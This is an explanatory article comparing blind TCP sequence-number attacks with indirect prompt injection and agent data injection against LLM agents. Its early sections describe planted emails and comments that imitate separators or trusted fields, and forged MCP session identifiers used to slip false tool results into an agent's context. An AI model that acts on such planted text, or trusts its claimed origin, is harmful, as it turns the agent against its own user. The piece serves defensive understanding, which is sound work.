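# Blind injection into AI agent contexts, and what TCP sequence-number attacks teach about stopping it

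## What a blind attacker can do, on a network and in an agent's context

In a blind attack, the attacker can send messages to a communication channel but cannot read what passes through it, including the replies. The attacker must therefore guess whatever the receiver checks before accepting a message. Network engineers have worked on this problem since 1985, chiefly in the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which has long carried most of the Internet's web pages and email. AI agents now have the same weakness. An agent is a program in which a large language model reads material, decides on actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Its actions depend on its context, which is everything the model receives for a task: the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool results, retrieved pages and earlier steps. An outsider who can place text with a false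 origin in that context may change the agent's actions without ever seeing the context.

A blind attacker can send forged packets (the small units in which networks carry data) but can't receive the replies. The usual cause is location. A gateway that relays traffic between two machines is on the path and can read, change or drop whatever it forwards. A machine off the path can send packets under anyone's address, but the network delivers the replies to the real owner of that address. Designers of Internet protocols normally plan for a far stronger attacker. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) starts from an attacker with nearly complete control of the channel, who can read, remove or alter any packet and add forged ones without anyone noticing. Many attacks need much less control. For example, an attacker who can only read packets can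 still steal a password that crosses the network unencrypted.

In *Unfortunate History of Transient Numeric Identifiers*, Gont and Arce (2023) assume a blind attacker who sees only their own incoming traffic but can open ordinary connections to the target machines and study the values those machines assign. If the values follow a pattern, the attacker can use one from their own connection to predict the value in someone else's. A long number therefore gives no protection if the next one is easy to work out.

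Rescorla and Korver warn designers not to assume that every attacker is off the path, so a check that stops only blind attackers gives partial protection. It is still worth having, because almost any machine on the Internet can send packets to either of two hosts, but few sit on the path between them.

### The parts of TCP that matter here

TCP cuts a stream of bytes into packets and reassembles it at the far end, even when packets go missing or arrive out of order. An address and a port number at each end identify a connection. The port is a 16-bit number that identifies a program or service on the machine. An off-path attacker has to know or guess all four values, as Gont and Bellovin point out in *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* (2012).

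Within a connection every byte has a 32-bit sequence number, which allows 2^32 or about 4.3 billion values before the count wraps round to zero. Each side starts counting from its own initial sequence number (ISN). The receiver uses the numbers to order the bytes, notice gaps and throw away duplicates, and it accepts only data that falls within a certain range, the acceptance window. Eddy, in *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard, defines the range by an inequality. If the receiver expects byte *n* next and has room for *w* bytes, data starting at number *s* passes when

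$$n \le s < n + w.$$

Data that starts earlier but ends inside the range passes as well. Anything else the receiver discards.

Before any of this can work, the two sides must learn each other's starting numbers. They do so in an exchange of three messages, the three-way handshake. Suppose machine A wants to reach machine B:

1. A sends a packet marked SYN, for "synchronise", with its own ISN, say 1000.
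2. B replies with its own ISN, say 5000, and acknowledges 1001, the next number it expects from A.
3. A acknowledges 5001.

B passes data to the waiting program only once the exchange is complete. The exchange was originally meant to catch delayed SYNs left over from earlier connections, and had little to do with attackers. Eddy explains that B cannot distinguish these from new SYNs, so the sender has to confirm each one.

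Protection against forgery came as a by-product. The Internet Protocol, which TCP runs on, does not authenticate the sender's address, so anyone can write A's address on a packet. But B sends its reply to A, and the reply contains the number 5000. Whoever answers with 5001 has presumably received that reply and can therefore receive traffic at A's address. A bank makes a similar check when it mails a code to a customer's home and asks the customer to type it in.

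Returning the right sequence number shows that someone can read packets sent to the claimed address, but not who, since an attacker on the path can read the number too. If an outsider can predict the number without seeing those packets, returning it shows nothing. Robert Morris described an address-spoofing attack based on this flaw in 1985. Gont and Bellovin's paper is about choosing better sequence numbers, but they call good ones "a palliative measure" at best and name cryptographic authentication as the proper solution.

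### How an agent's context comes together

An agent also receives messages from several parties and has to keep track of who sent what. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The context begins with a system prompt, in which the developer lists the available tools and sets rules of behaviour. The agent software appends the user's request and sends everything to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to fetch recent emails. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

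At each turn, the model receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email, along with the tags, brackets, quotation marks and field names that separate them. Choi and colleagues find such separators at three levels: between tool calls, between records within a result, and between fields within a record.

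An email record shows why the lowest level matters. The email service fills in the sender field, while the person who wrote the message chose every character of the body. Choi and colleagues call the sender field trusted data and the body untrusted data, and an agent may need the sender field to decide how far to rely on the body. A conventional program would hold the two in separate variables, so nothing in the body could change the sender's name. In the agent's context, only a few punctuation marks separate them, and the author of the body can type punctuation marks too.

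Many tool results now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*). MCP's main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

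The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application. A server is a local or remote program that offers tools and data. The host runs a separate client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. The host collects the servers' responses and holds the full conversation. By design, a server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers, so each server adds text to a context that it cannot read.

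MCP specifies the format of messages and leaves the handling of context to the application. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a client asks a weather tool about New York and receives a structured message with a part labelled as text, containing three lines of ordinary prose about the temperature and conditions. Software can verify the message's structure exactly, but the example has no field for who first wrote the text. That omission matters much more for a web page or a comment thread than for a weather report. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team said it was safest to regard anything that a tool treats as external as a possible source of untrusted content.

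### Three positions for a blind attacker

In the classic attack, the attacker puts another machine's address in a packet's header as the sender and sends the packet to the target. To get data into a connection, the attacker also needs an acceptable sequence number and the four values that identify the connection.

A blind attacker has a second possible position when a server passes messages on to many clients. Such a server commonly gives each client a session identifier to tell them apart. In older versions of MCP, as Willison shows, a client could ask to open a session, receive an identifier, and attach it to the tool call that followed. An attacker who presents someone else's identifier doesn't need to forge an address. The attacker connects normally and receives replies on that connection, while the server delivers the planted message to the victim. The attacker is blind only to the victim's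 session and has only the identifier left to guess. A flaw of this kind in MCP software let outsiders send forged tool results to other people's agents. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the session identifier.

The remaining position requires no access to any connection. The attacker puts text where an agent's tool may fetch it, such as in a product review, a comment on a software project or an email to the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls this attacker an "external-content adversary", someone who controls material that an application may later retrieve or summarise. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, the tools and the websites are not malicious and work as their makers intended, and that the attacker can change neither the system prompt nor the user's request.

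The website holds the comment, and the tool copies it faithfully. Only the origin that the text claims for itself is false. Encrypting and authenticating the connection between the tool and the site would change nothing, because that would only certify that the text came from the site, which it did. Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a single email whose body imitates the start of another email, apparently from someone else, so that the model may read it as two messages.

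In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent will read to make the agent act against its user's intentions. In the best-known form, the agent treats the planted text as an instruction. Choi and colleagues call the attack agent data injection when the agent instead treats the text as trusted data, such as an author's name.

An attacker who writes a public comment is blind in the sense that they cannot see the user's request, the other tool results or the text that will surround the comment in the context. They have to guess what will look authentic there, which is harder the more contexts differ from one another. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent presents its data, and argue that attackers can recover it in practice. A format that is the same for every user gives little protection, like the port number of a public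 web server, which attackers already know.

### Checks by software and checks by a model

A provenance check is any test of where a piece of content came from. In TCP's check, software compares a packet's sequence number with an acceptance window, and a number just outside the window fails just as one a billion away does. Because the set of accepted values has a definite size, an engineer can calculate how many guesses an attacker will need. The receiver drops any packet that fails, so the program behind it never gets the data.

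Older injection attacks on databases and web pages also targeted software that required an exact match. The attacker's punctuation had to match what the parser, the routine that splits text into its parts, treated as a boundary. Programmers therefore adopted escaping, which puts an extra character before a quotation mark so that the parser always reads it as ordinary text. Choi and colleagues found that language models are less strict, and the models they tested often took escaped or malformed marks for real boundaries that a parser would have rejected. An imitation therefore only has to be close enough, and how close differs from model to model. Because nobody can count the imitations a model will accept, the attacker's odds have to be measured by experiment and can't be calculated in advance as they can for a 32-bit number.

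A model's check is also weaker than exact matching because a passage that fails it is already in the context. The model can reject the passage only by giving it no weight in what follows, and nothing guarantees that unless other software stands between the model and its tools. Exact matching, however, settles only narrow questions. A program can confirm that a session identifier is correct, but it cannot tell from the text of a comment whether the person named in it wrote it. Often the tool did have that information, in a separate field supplied by the website, before the agent software combined everything into one text.

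Software can also check a nonce or a message authentication code (MAC), both of which are definite values it can compare. A nonce is a random value generated for one use, such as one request or one reading of a page, so a reply that contains it almost certainly comes from someone who saw the request. Nonces and session identifiers protect a channel only while the attacker cannot read them, since anyone who has seen the value can repeat it. A MAC is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, which the receiver recomputes and compares. It still protects against forgery when an attacker can read it, because the tag for one message is not valid for another and making a new one requires the key. A blind attacker has no recorded message to replay, but an eavesdropper can record one and resend it with its valid tag, so protocols often include a nonce or a counter in the data the tag covers.

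## Predictable TCP sequence numbers and the keyed generator that replaced them

TCP's designers did not mean the initial sequence number (ISN) to be a secret. *Transmission Control Protocol* (Postel, ed., 1981) was the US Defense Department's standard for the protocol, and engineers worked from it, with amendments, until 2022. It has each machine take its ISNs from a 32-bit counter that rises by one about every 4 microseconds and wraps round to zero after about four and a half hours.

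The counter protected against stale packets. Two programs may close a connection and immediately open another between the same addresses and ports while a packet from the first is still crossing the network. If the new connection reused the same sequence numbers, the receiver could accept the old data as new. With a steadily rising counter, the new connection normally starts above the numbers the old one used. Postel assumed that no packet would stay in the network longer than 2 minutes, far less time than the counter takes to repeat. The section covers delayed packets, duplicates, and machines that crash and lose their record of what they sent, but it doesn't cover forged source addresses.

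### One ordinary connection gives the counter away

Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, made the number even easier to predict. Their 4.2BSD version of Unix, which contained one of the more popular TCP implementations, kept a single counter for the whole machine. The counter went up by 128 once a second and by another 64 after each new connection. Morris (1985), in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*, showed that anyone could open an ordinary connection to such a machine and read its current ISN from the handshake reply. The next connection's ISN would be 64 higher, plus 128 for every second that had passed in between. An outsider therefore had to consider only a handful of the 4.3 billion possible values.

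A forger who could find the new ISN by addition could complete the handshake blind, acknowledging the ISN without receiving the reply that carried it. The target would then treat the connection as open, and the forger could send it data but not receive any.

How much harm an attacker can do over a one-way connection depends on what the target accepts over it. 4.2BSD machines offered a remote execution service that compared the sender's address with a list of trusted machines. If the address was on the list, the service read a user name and a command and ran the command without asking for a password. Since anyone can forge an address, the only remaining obstacle was the TCP sequence number, which was meant for bookkeeping. The attacker did not need to see any output, because a single command could permanently change the machine's settings.

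The impersonated machine would receive a reply to a request it had never made and would normally answer with a reset, which closes the forged connection. Morris's attack therefore depended on that machine being unable to respond, and he found that an attacker could cause this by overloading it. Even when the machine could respond, the reset was not a dependable safeguard, because, as Gont and Bellovin note, forged commands can arrive and run before the reset arrives.

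Morris considered making the numbers "very random" but doubted that this would work. Searching 32 bits by brute force would not be worthwhile, but a forger could open as many test connections as needed to find regularities in the generator. He preferred that machines trust only others on the same physical network, and that gateways reject any packet arriving from outside with an internal source address.

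### Why a faster clock did not help

Bell Labs gave its technical reports free to anyone who asked, including the one containing Morris's finding. Gwyn (1988), in *Morris Tech Report*, recommended the report to other Unix users and said local experts had told him the weakness had become harder to exploit. Berkeley's next release, 4.3BSD, had raised the speed of the counter from 128 to 125,000 a second. Bellovin, in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (April 1989), called this change "meaningless". The difficulty of predicting the counter depended on how finely it moved, not on its average speed. It still moved in one known jump each second, and an attacker could add 125,000 as easily as 128.

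Bellovin then worked out whether a true 4-microsecond clock, as in the 1981 standard, would have stopped the attack. An attacker can read the clock at one moment and needs to know its value slightly later. The clock's advance in between depends on the round-trip time between attacker and target, which the attacker can measure. Bellovin assumed that on a stable network the measurement would be good to about 10 milliseconds, which leaves

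$$\frac{10\ \text{ms}}{4\ \mu\text{s}} = 2{,}500$$

possible values. At 5 seconds per attempt, he estimated a reasonable chance of success within 7,500 seconds and near-certainty within a day. Simple probability agrees. If each attempt has a 1 in 2,500 chance, the 1,500 attempts that fit into 7,500 seconds succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2500}\right)^{1500} \approx 45\%,$$

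and a day's 17,280 attempts do so about 99.9% of the time. A machine that followed the standard to the letter was thus about as hard to attack as one that picked 11 random bits.

Irregular delays inside the target make this harder. On a computer of the time that ran 6 million instructions a second, one clock tick lasted about 25 instructions, so an interrupt at the wrong moment could shift the ISN noticeably. But faster processors shorten these delays, and better networks make the round-trip time steadier. Bellovin was not reassured by the idea that "the security of a network relies on its low quality of service".

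In suggesting repairs, Bellovin anticipated most of what later went wrong. Adding a random amount to the counter would help only if the amount had enough bits. Many pseudo-random generators also compute each output from the previous one, so an attacker who has seen one output may be able to calculate the next. Bellovin preferred to encrypt a simple counter with a secret key, using the Data Encryption Standard, then the usual cipher. He also warned against using the machine's start-up time as the key, because outsiders can often learn roughly when a machine restarted and try every possibility near that time.

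### The attack on Shimomura's machines

On 25 December 1994 an attacker used this method against the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher in California. In January 1995 Shimomura presented the case at a conference and the *New York Times* reported it. He then posted an account based on his records of the traffic.

The attacker first looked for signs of which machines trusted each other. Twenty connection attempts to a workstation then showed that each ISN was exactly 128,000 higher than the last. Posing as a server that the workstation trusted, the attacker used this pattern to acknowledge the ISN sent to the real server, then made the workstation extend its list of trusted machines. This took less than 16 seconds from the first forged packet. About half an hour later, the attacker reached another system by taking over a login session in which someone had already entered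 a password. Zalewski (2002), in *Strange Attractors and TCP/IP Sequence Number Analysis - One Year Later*, names the attacker as Kevin Mitnick.

Ten years had gone by since Morris's report. His method worked essentially unchanged, down to the reliance on address-based trust.

### A separate number space for each connection

Bellovin (1996), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, still thought cryptographic authentication the right answer but expected it to take a long time to arrive. He proposed a change that any machine could make on its own, without the other end having to know about it. Gont and Bellovin revised the proposal in 2012 and wrote the key into the formula:

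$$\text{ISN} = M + F(\text{local address},\ \text{local port},\ \text{remote address},\ \text{remote port},\ \text{secret key})$$

*M* is the old 4-microsecond clock. *F* is a pseudorandom function. It returns the same output for the same inputs, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. A cryptographic hash of the inputs can serve as *F*. The two addresses and two ports identify the connection, so *F* gives each connection its own fixed offset from the clock. The machine generates the secret key and shares it with nobody.

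Suppose an attacker opens a connection from their own address and sees the number $M_a + F_a$. The connection they want to forge will start at $M_v + F_v$. The gap between the two is

$$(M_v - M_a) + (F_v - F_a) \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

The attacker can estimate the first bracket by timing, as in Bellovin's 1989 calculation. The second bracket depends on the key and could be any 32-bit value, so the sample no longer helps.

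This protection disappears if an outsider can compute *F*. The attacker could subtract $F_a$ from the observed number to get the clock, then add $F_v$ to get the victim's ISN. Gont and Bellovin expect attackers to know which hash function is used, so keeping it secret is no defence. An attacker who collects enough ISNs can also try every possible key until one reproduces them all, so Gont and Bellovin recommend a key of about 128 bits. They accept MD5, a fast hash function with known weaknesses, because they judge that recovering the key would take more effort than a guessed ISN is worth.

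Random ISNs would also stop the guessing, and they seem simpler than the keyed formula, but they would often delay clients that reconnect quickly. TCP keeps a record of a finished connection for twice the maximum packet lifetime and normally refuses to open the same connection again during that time. This wait does more than the clock to keep old packets out, but it hinders clients that reconnect often, so Berkeley's programmers added a shortcut. If a new request carries a higher sequence number than the old connection had used, the server treats it as new and accepts it early. Random ISNs would fail that comparison about half the time, but the keyed formula passes it because *F* stays constant for a given connection while the clock keeps rising. Servers could instead keep a record of every closed connection, which would take more memory.

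The shortcut depends only on the number chosen by the side that opens the connection. OpenBSD, a security-focused relative of Berkeley Unix, has relied on this since June 2007. According to Gont and Arce, it uses the keyed formula when it opens a connection and a plain random number when it answers one.

Adoption was uneven. In July 1996, Ts'o (1996) wrote on a Linux mailing list that Linux already used Bellovin's technique. In the same discussion, Cox (1996) explained that versions before 2.0.4 had used a somewhat faster version of the 1981 clock. Elsewhere, according to a 2001 Network World Fusion column, vendors had tried to close the hole after the 1994 attack but had not added the protections Bellovin recommended.

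### Generators that only looked random

Many vendors kept the shared counter and moved it forward by random amounts. In a 2001 advisory, CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security flaws, used an argument from Tim Newsham of the security firm Guardent to explain why this fails even when the amounts are perfectly random. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random amounts clusters around its average. If each connection adds anything from 0 to 100,000, the counter could move by up to 10 million after 100 connections, but in about 95% of cases it will have moved by 5 million, give or take 570,000. An attacker who has sampled the counter once or twice can therefore narrow the search a great deal. Injecting data into an open connection doesn't require the exact number, because the receiver accepts a window of values.

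In *Strange Attractors and TCP/IP Sequence Number Analysis*, Zalewski (2001) collected 100,000 consecutive ISNs from each operating system he tested. For each number, he plotted its increase over the previous one against the two increases before that. Independent random numbers would fill the resulting three-dimensional space evenly, but most systems produced clusters, lines or other shapes, so recent values helped predict the next. Zalewski's program learned the shape from the first 50,000 numbers and then tried to predict each of the remaining 50,000, with 5,000 guesses per number. If a 32-bit number is truly random, 5,000 guesses have about a 1 in 860,000 chance of including it. The following table shows how often the program succeeded in 2001 and in the follow-up a year later.

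| System | 2001 survey | 2002 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 98 SE | 100% | no result |
| Windows 2000 (2001), Windows XP (2002) | 12% | 12% |
| AIX | 100% | 100% |
| HP-UX 11 | 100% | 2–3% after a patch |
| IRIX 6.5 | 20% | 25% with its secure setting on |
| Cisco IOS | 20%, or 2% after a patch | 0% |
| Mac OS X | 17% | 0% |
| FreeBSD | 1% | 0% |
| Solaris, strongest setting | 66% from the same address, 0% from another | 0.02% |
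| NetWare 6 | no result | 90%, or 0% after a fix |
| Linux 2.2 | below 0.05% | no result |

Zalewski called the figures preliminary and advised against using them to rank systems. He gathered the data over good network connections, and the program only predicted recorded numbers and did not carry out attacks. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but no sampling problem could explain a success rate of 90% or 100% on a number that is supposed to be unpredictable.

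NetWare, Novell's network operating system, had the clearest example of a generator that looked random but was predictable. The popular scanning tool nmap rated its sequence numbers as very hard to predict, but the generator kept repeating the same small set of increments in a short cycle. Someone who had recorded the cycle could predict the next number nine times in ten. Novell supplied a corrected generator after Zalewski contacted the company.

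On Silicon Graphics' IRIX operating system, administrators could turn on a setting with MD5 in its name that was supposed to provide strong randomness. Even with it on, machines at different addresses received roughly the same sequence, so an attacker could use numbers collected from one address to help attack a connection from another. The keyed formula should prevent this, and Zalewski concluded that IRIX did not implement it properly.

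Solaris implemented the formula but still had a weakness. The 66% in the table applies to an attacker who had collected ISNs from the same address that the victim later used. For a fixed pair of addresses, only the ports change the value of *F*, and clients tend to reuse a few thousand ports. Solaris never seemed to change its key, so the offsets for those ports stayed valid. An attacker could record them while holding a temporary address from an Internet provider, give up the address, and then forge connections from whoever received it next. The same data gave a success rate of zero against all other addresses.

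Frequent key changes close this gap, and CERT/CC reported that the Linux developers replaced their key every five minutes. But after each change the offsets jump, and the numbers for a given connection can go backwards, which is the problem the formula was supposed to avoid. The advisory also described a compromise, adding a random increment to the output of the keyed formula. CERT/CC judged that this would make most attacks impractical, though still possible in theory.

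Results improved over the year for the vendors that addressed the problem. In 2002, Zalewski's program found no usable pattern in the output of Cisco's corrected generator or those in the free BSD systems. Zalewski found that many other vendors had ignored the problem or released fixes that they had apparently never tested with a known method. His program collected samples until regularities appeared, as Morris had expected a forger to do. A generator's output can look random, and even pass standard statistical tests, but still be predictable to someone who knows what to look for.

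### The same mistake in new protocols

Gont and Arce found that other numbers protocols assign for temporary use had the same history as TCP's ISN. The Internet Protocol, for example, gives packets an identification number so that a receiver can reassemble one that arrives in pieces. Many systems took this number from a global counter. In December 1998 a researcher showed that outsiders could use the counter to work out how many packets a machine was sending. That month the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Internet's standards body, published a revised specification of IPv6, the protocol's new version, which still suggested using a counter for the identification number. OpenBSD randomised the old version's numbers that December but did not randomise IPv6's until October 2003. Linux corrected its IPv6 numbering in November 2011, and in 2019 researchers reported flawed IPv6 generators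 in two popular operating systems.

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as those of websites into network addresses, relies on an identifier of only 16 bits, half the length of a TCP sequence number. A program that looks up a name attaches the identifier to its query and expects to find it in the reply. An outsider who guesses it can supply a false address for the name. The 1987 specification did not explain how to choose the identifier. Researchers described guessing attacks in 1993 and found predictable identifiers in 1997, and three separate findings in 2007 concerned software from Microsoft, OpenBSD and the makers of the widely used BIND server. BIND did randomise its identifiers by then, but 16 bits were too few against an attacker who could trigger many queries at once. In January 2009 the IETF required DNS software to randomise identifiers and to verify that each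 reply carried the right one. A year later a researcher found that a Windows mail service with its own DNS code used predictable identifiers and accepted replies without comparing them with the query, so random identifiers alone would not have protected it.

Gont and Arce trace most of these failures to the specifications. Some, like the DNS specification, leave the choice of number open, and programmers use a counter. Others require more than the protocol needs. Early IPv6 specifications required machines to build part of their own address from their network card's hardware address, although that part only had to be unique. This made addresses easier to scan for and let outsiders follow a device from one network to another. The clock in the 1981 TCP specification has the same fault, since a single global counter was only one way to keep old packets out, and it was predictable. Other systems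 are vulnerable because programmers did not follow good advice that already existed.

The keyed formula was also slow to enter the TCP standard. Bellovin's 1996 memo was informational and did not formally amend the standard. Gont and Bellovin's revision did so in 2012, 27 years after Morris's report. In the current standard, Eddy recommends the formula but does not require it, though he does require that outsiders be unable to compute *F*. The formula is also optional in Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices, where developers choose at build time between the keyed generator and a single global sequence variable.

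Benjamin Kaduk, who reviewed the draft of that standard in September 2021, asked why it did not make randomised ISNs mandatory. He argued that protection against off-path attackers was by then a basic expectation of any new protocol. Joe Touch, a long-time participant in TCP standards work, replied that requirements for a protocol as old as TCP should change slowly, and that he had seen no evidence of such attacks on ordinary end systems. Kaduk's case seems stronger on implementation burden, since the formula needs only one secret key and no steady supply of random numbers. Kaduk also suggested that a key set once in the factory and never changed would probably do. Solaris shows that such a key is not enough where addresses pass from one user to another.

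### Why the formula does not replace authentication

Touch also called randomisation no substitute for real security, and the formula's inventors agree. An eavesdropper who catches the opening packets of a victim's connection can read $M_v + F_v$. By comparing it with a number from their own connection, they can also work out the gap $F_v - F_a$, which stays the same until the key changes. After that, they could forge the victim's connection without seeing its packets. Gont and Bellovin regard the added danger as modest, because someone in that position can already take over connections in progress, but they still want machines to keep attackers from seeing such packets.

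Gont and Bellovin also found that some mail and DNS servers in 2012 still accepted an IP address as proof of identity, as 4.2BSD had in 1985. For these cases they recommend protocols that authenticate each packet with a cryptographic key, such as IPsec or the TCP Authentication Option. They write that their own generator is "not a replacement for cryptographic authentication".

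## How wide acceptance windows and repeated tries shorten the search

The keyed formula makes a TCP connection's initial sequence number unpredictable, but an open connection still has far less than 32 bits of protection. An attacker must acknowledge one exact number to complete a handshake blind, but once the connection is open, the receiver accepts any sequence number inside its acceptance window, which commonly covers tens of thousands of values.

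### One guess per window

Under the 1981 standard, a receiver closed the connection on any reset whose sequence number lay in the window. For a window *w* numbers wide, guesses spaced *w* apart cover the whole range, and one of them must land inside. There are 2^32/*w* such guesses. If the window is equally likely to be anywhere, the attacker finds it about halfway through on average, so the mean number of tries is

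$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2^{32}}{w} = \frac{2^{31}}{w}.$$

*Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks* (Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal, 2010) calculates the average number of tries a blind attacker needs for two common default window sizes. A window of 32,768 bytes takes 65,536 tries, and a window of 65,535 bytes takes 32,768. Guessing the exact 32-bit sequence number would take an average of 2^31 tries, about 2.1 billion. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact window size, because spacing the guesses too closely only means sending more of them.

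Wider windows let a sender keep more data in transit, so default sizes tend to rise with connection speeds. The original window field allows at most 65,535 bytes, but the window scaling option raises that limit. A window of 2^20 bytes, about a million, reduces the mean number of tries to 2,048.

### Watson's attack on routing sessions

Paul Watson presented this calculation in *Slipping in the Window*, a paper at the 2004 CanSecWest security conference, and wrote a program to demonstrate the attack. CISA's *Vulnerabilities in TCP*, a US government alert from that April, gives his estimates for a window of 65,535 bytes. Over a DSL line sending 250 packets a second, an attacker could get a packet accepted about every 5 minutes. Over a faster T-1 line, it would take about 15 seconds. Both times are consistent with sending about 65,500 packets to cover the entire range, so an average attack would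 take roughly half as long.

Tim Newsham had already pointed out in CERT/CC's 2001 advisory that guesses could be a window apart. A 2004 advisory said that people had until recently believed such attacks impractical. Savola (2004) replied on a network operators' mailing list, "Believed by whom, is the question," and noted that an earlier draft document had described the problem specifically for routers. Watson's contribution was to quantify the attack and show that it worked.

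Routers were the most exposed because of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which Internet providers use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Two neighbouring routers keep one TCP connection open for as long as they exchange routes, which gives an attacker time to send enough guesses, whereas a typical web connection closes too soon. The attacker can often find the connection's addresses easily, and its ports tend to stay the same. A reset also does more damage, because the routers must reconnect and rebuild their routing tables. One reset causes a brief interruption, but CERT/CC warned that a sustained attack could cut off service to a large part of the Internet.

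Network operators disagreed about how practical this was, mainly because of the port numbers. According to the website BGPexpert, routers almost always used windows of around 16,000 bytes. Covering the range would then take about 268,000 packets, or several minutes on a DSL line, if the attacker knew both ports. The server's port is fixed and public, but the other side may choose its own. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list for North American operators calculated the worst case for two routers from one manufacturer:

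$$262{,}144 \times 3{,}976 \times 2 \approx 2.08\ \text{billion packets}.$$

Here 262,144 is the number of windows to try and 3,976 is the number of possible ports. The factor of 2 accounts for the attacker not knowing which router opened the connection. At 10,000 packets a second, the full search would take 57.9 hours. Gilmore (2004), in *TCP RST attack (the cause of all that MD5-o-rama)*, estimated about 29 hours on average and thought most networks would notice such a flood. His argument depends on routers choosing their ports unpredictably. Where they didn't, Watson's shorter times applied.

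### Effective bits

Effective bits make these cases easier to compare. If a field has *N* possible values and the receiver would accept *A* of them, the number of effective bits is

$$b = \log_2\frac{N}{A},$$

and a single guess succeeds with probability 1/2^*b*. A 32-bit sequence number with a window of 65,535 has 16 effective bits. With a window of a million it has 12, about the same as the clock that Bellovin estimated an attacker could narrow to 2,500 values.

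An unpredictable port adds to the number of bits the attacker has to guess, because the port and the sequence number must both be right in the same packet. OpenBSD began choosing ports at random in 1996. By its figures, this lengthened a reset attack at T-1 speed from 13 seconds to 7.5 days, roughly 50,000 times as long, which corresponds to between 15 and 16 extra bits. Gont and Arce recount that in 2011 the IETF recommended drawing ports at random from 1024 to 65535, which gives just under 16 bits. In 2023, they found that some popular operating systems still did not randomise their ports.

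The chance that *k* guesses succeed depends on whether the secret changes between them. An attacker who guesses a fixed value can cross off each failure, so for *k* up to 2^*b*,

$$P_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{k}{2^b}.$$

If the receiver draws a new value after every try, earlier failures tell the attacker nothing, and

$$P_{\text{redrawn}} = 1 - \left(1 - 2^{-b}\right)^k \approx 1 - e^{-k/2^b}.$$

An attacker who makes 2^*b* guesses is certain to find a fixed value but has only a 63% chance of finding one that is redrawn after each guess. The mean number of guesses is about 2^*b*/2 for a fixed value and 2^*b* for a redrawn one, so redrawing adds only one bit of protection against guessing. When the number of guesses *k* is small compared with 2^*b*, the attacker's chance of success is almost the same in both cases. Redrawing helps much more when a value leaks, because whatever the attacker learned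 about the old value becomes useless.

A defender can add bits, and can also reduce *k* by limiting how often anyone may guess or by keeping connections short. Reducing *k* works only as long as the limit holds, and an attacker with many machines may get around a per-machine limit.

### Sizing a value against guessing

Suppose a server gives a client a 128-bit random identifier that stays valid for a year, and an attacker makes a million guesses a second for the whole year. The total is

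$$10^6 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \approx 3.15 \times 10^{13}\ \text{guesses},$$

or about 2^45. Dividing by 2^128 gives a chance of success of roughly 1 in 10^25. The following table compares this with shorter values under the same attack.

| Effective bits | Time to try every value | Chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.07 seconds | certain |
| 32 | 72 minutes | certain |
| 64 | 585,000 years | 1 in 585,000 |
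| 128 | 1.1 × 10^25 years | 1 in 1.1 × 10^25 |

A busy server accepts many identifiers at once, and an attacker may need to guess only one of them. A million valid identifiers reduce the effective length by about 20 bits, since a million is close to 2^20. With 128-bit identifiers, the attacker's chance of success over the year is still only about 1 in 10^19. With 64-bit identifiers, the same attacker would expect to guess a valid one within about seven months.

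Version 3 of the Layer Two Tunneling Protocol (L2TPv3), which carries one network's traffic across another, was designed to resist blind injection by letting each data packet carry a random "cookie" of up to 64 bits, unrelated to the cookies in web browsers. RIPE's *L2TP Security*, a presentation to network operators, recommends the cookie as a light defence against blind attackers and stray packets. RIPE assumes an attacker can predict the tunnel's session identifier, but the attacker would still have to guess the cookie. The receiver accepts only one value, so a 64-bit cookie leaves the attacker 2^64 possibilities to search.

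*Keyed IPv6 Tunnel* (Konstantynowicz et al., 2017) requires the full 64-bit cookie for its version of the tunnel because of the risk of brute-force blind insertion. Using a cookie is also more practical than trusting an IP address, because an operator can replace a compromised cookie far more easily than a compromised address, according to the original L2TPv3 specification (quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, 2013). Like a session identifier, the cookie stops only attackers who cannot read the packets.

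### Narrower checks for open TCP connections

TCP's designers could not lengthen the sequence number without breaking compatibility, but they could make receivers stricter about which values to accept. RFC 5961, a 2010 standard by Ramaiah and colleagues, proposed three changes. The first is that a receiver should still silently drop a reset whose number is outside the window, but should close the connection only if the number exactly matches the next one it expects. An attacker must then guess all 32 bits, which raises the mean number of packets needed from 2^31/*w* to 2^31, where *w* is the window size. At 250 packets a second, with a window of 65,535, the average attack goes from about two minutes to 99 days.

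Accepting only exact matches would reject some genuine resets, which may carry a slightly different number if earlier packets are late or missing. When a reset is in the window but not exact, the receiver discards it and sends the other end of the connection a challenge acknowledgement, which is an ordinary acknowledgement containing the number the receiver expects next. If the other machine really has closed the connection, it has no record of it and replies with a second reset that uses the number from the challenge. That reset matches exactly and closes the connection. A blind attacker never receives the challenge, so it can't copy the number into a second reset. As in the three-way handshake, the receiver tests whether the sender can read traffic at the claimed address.

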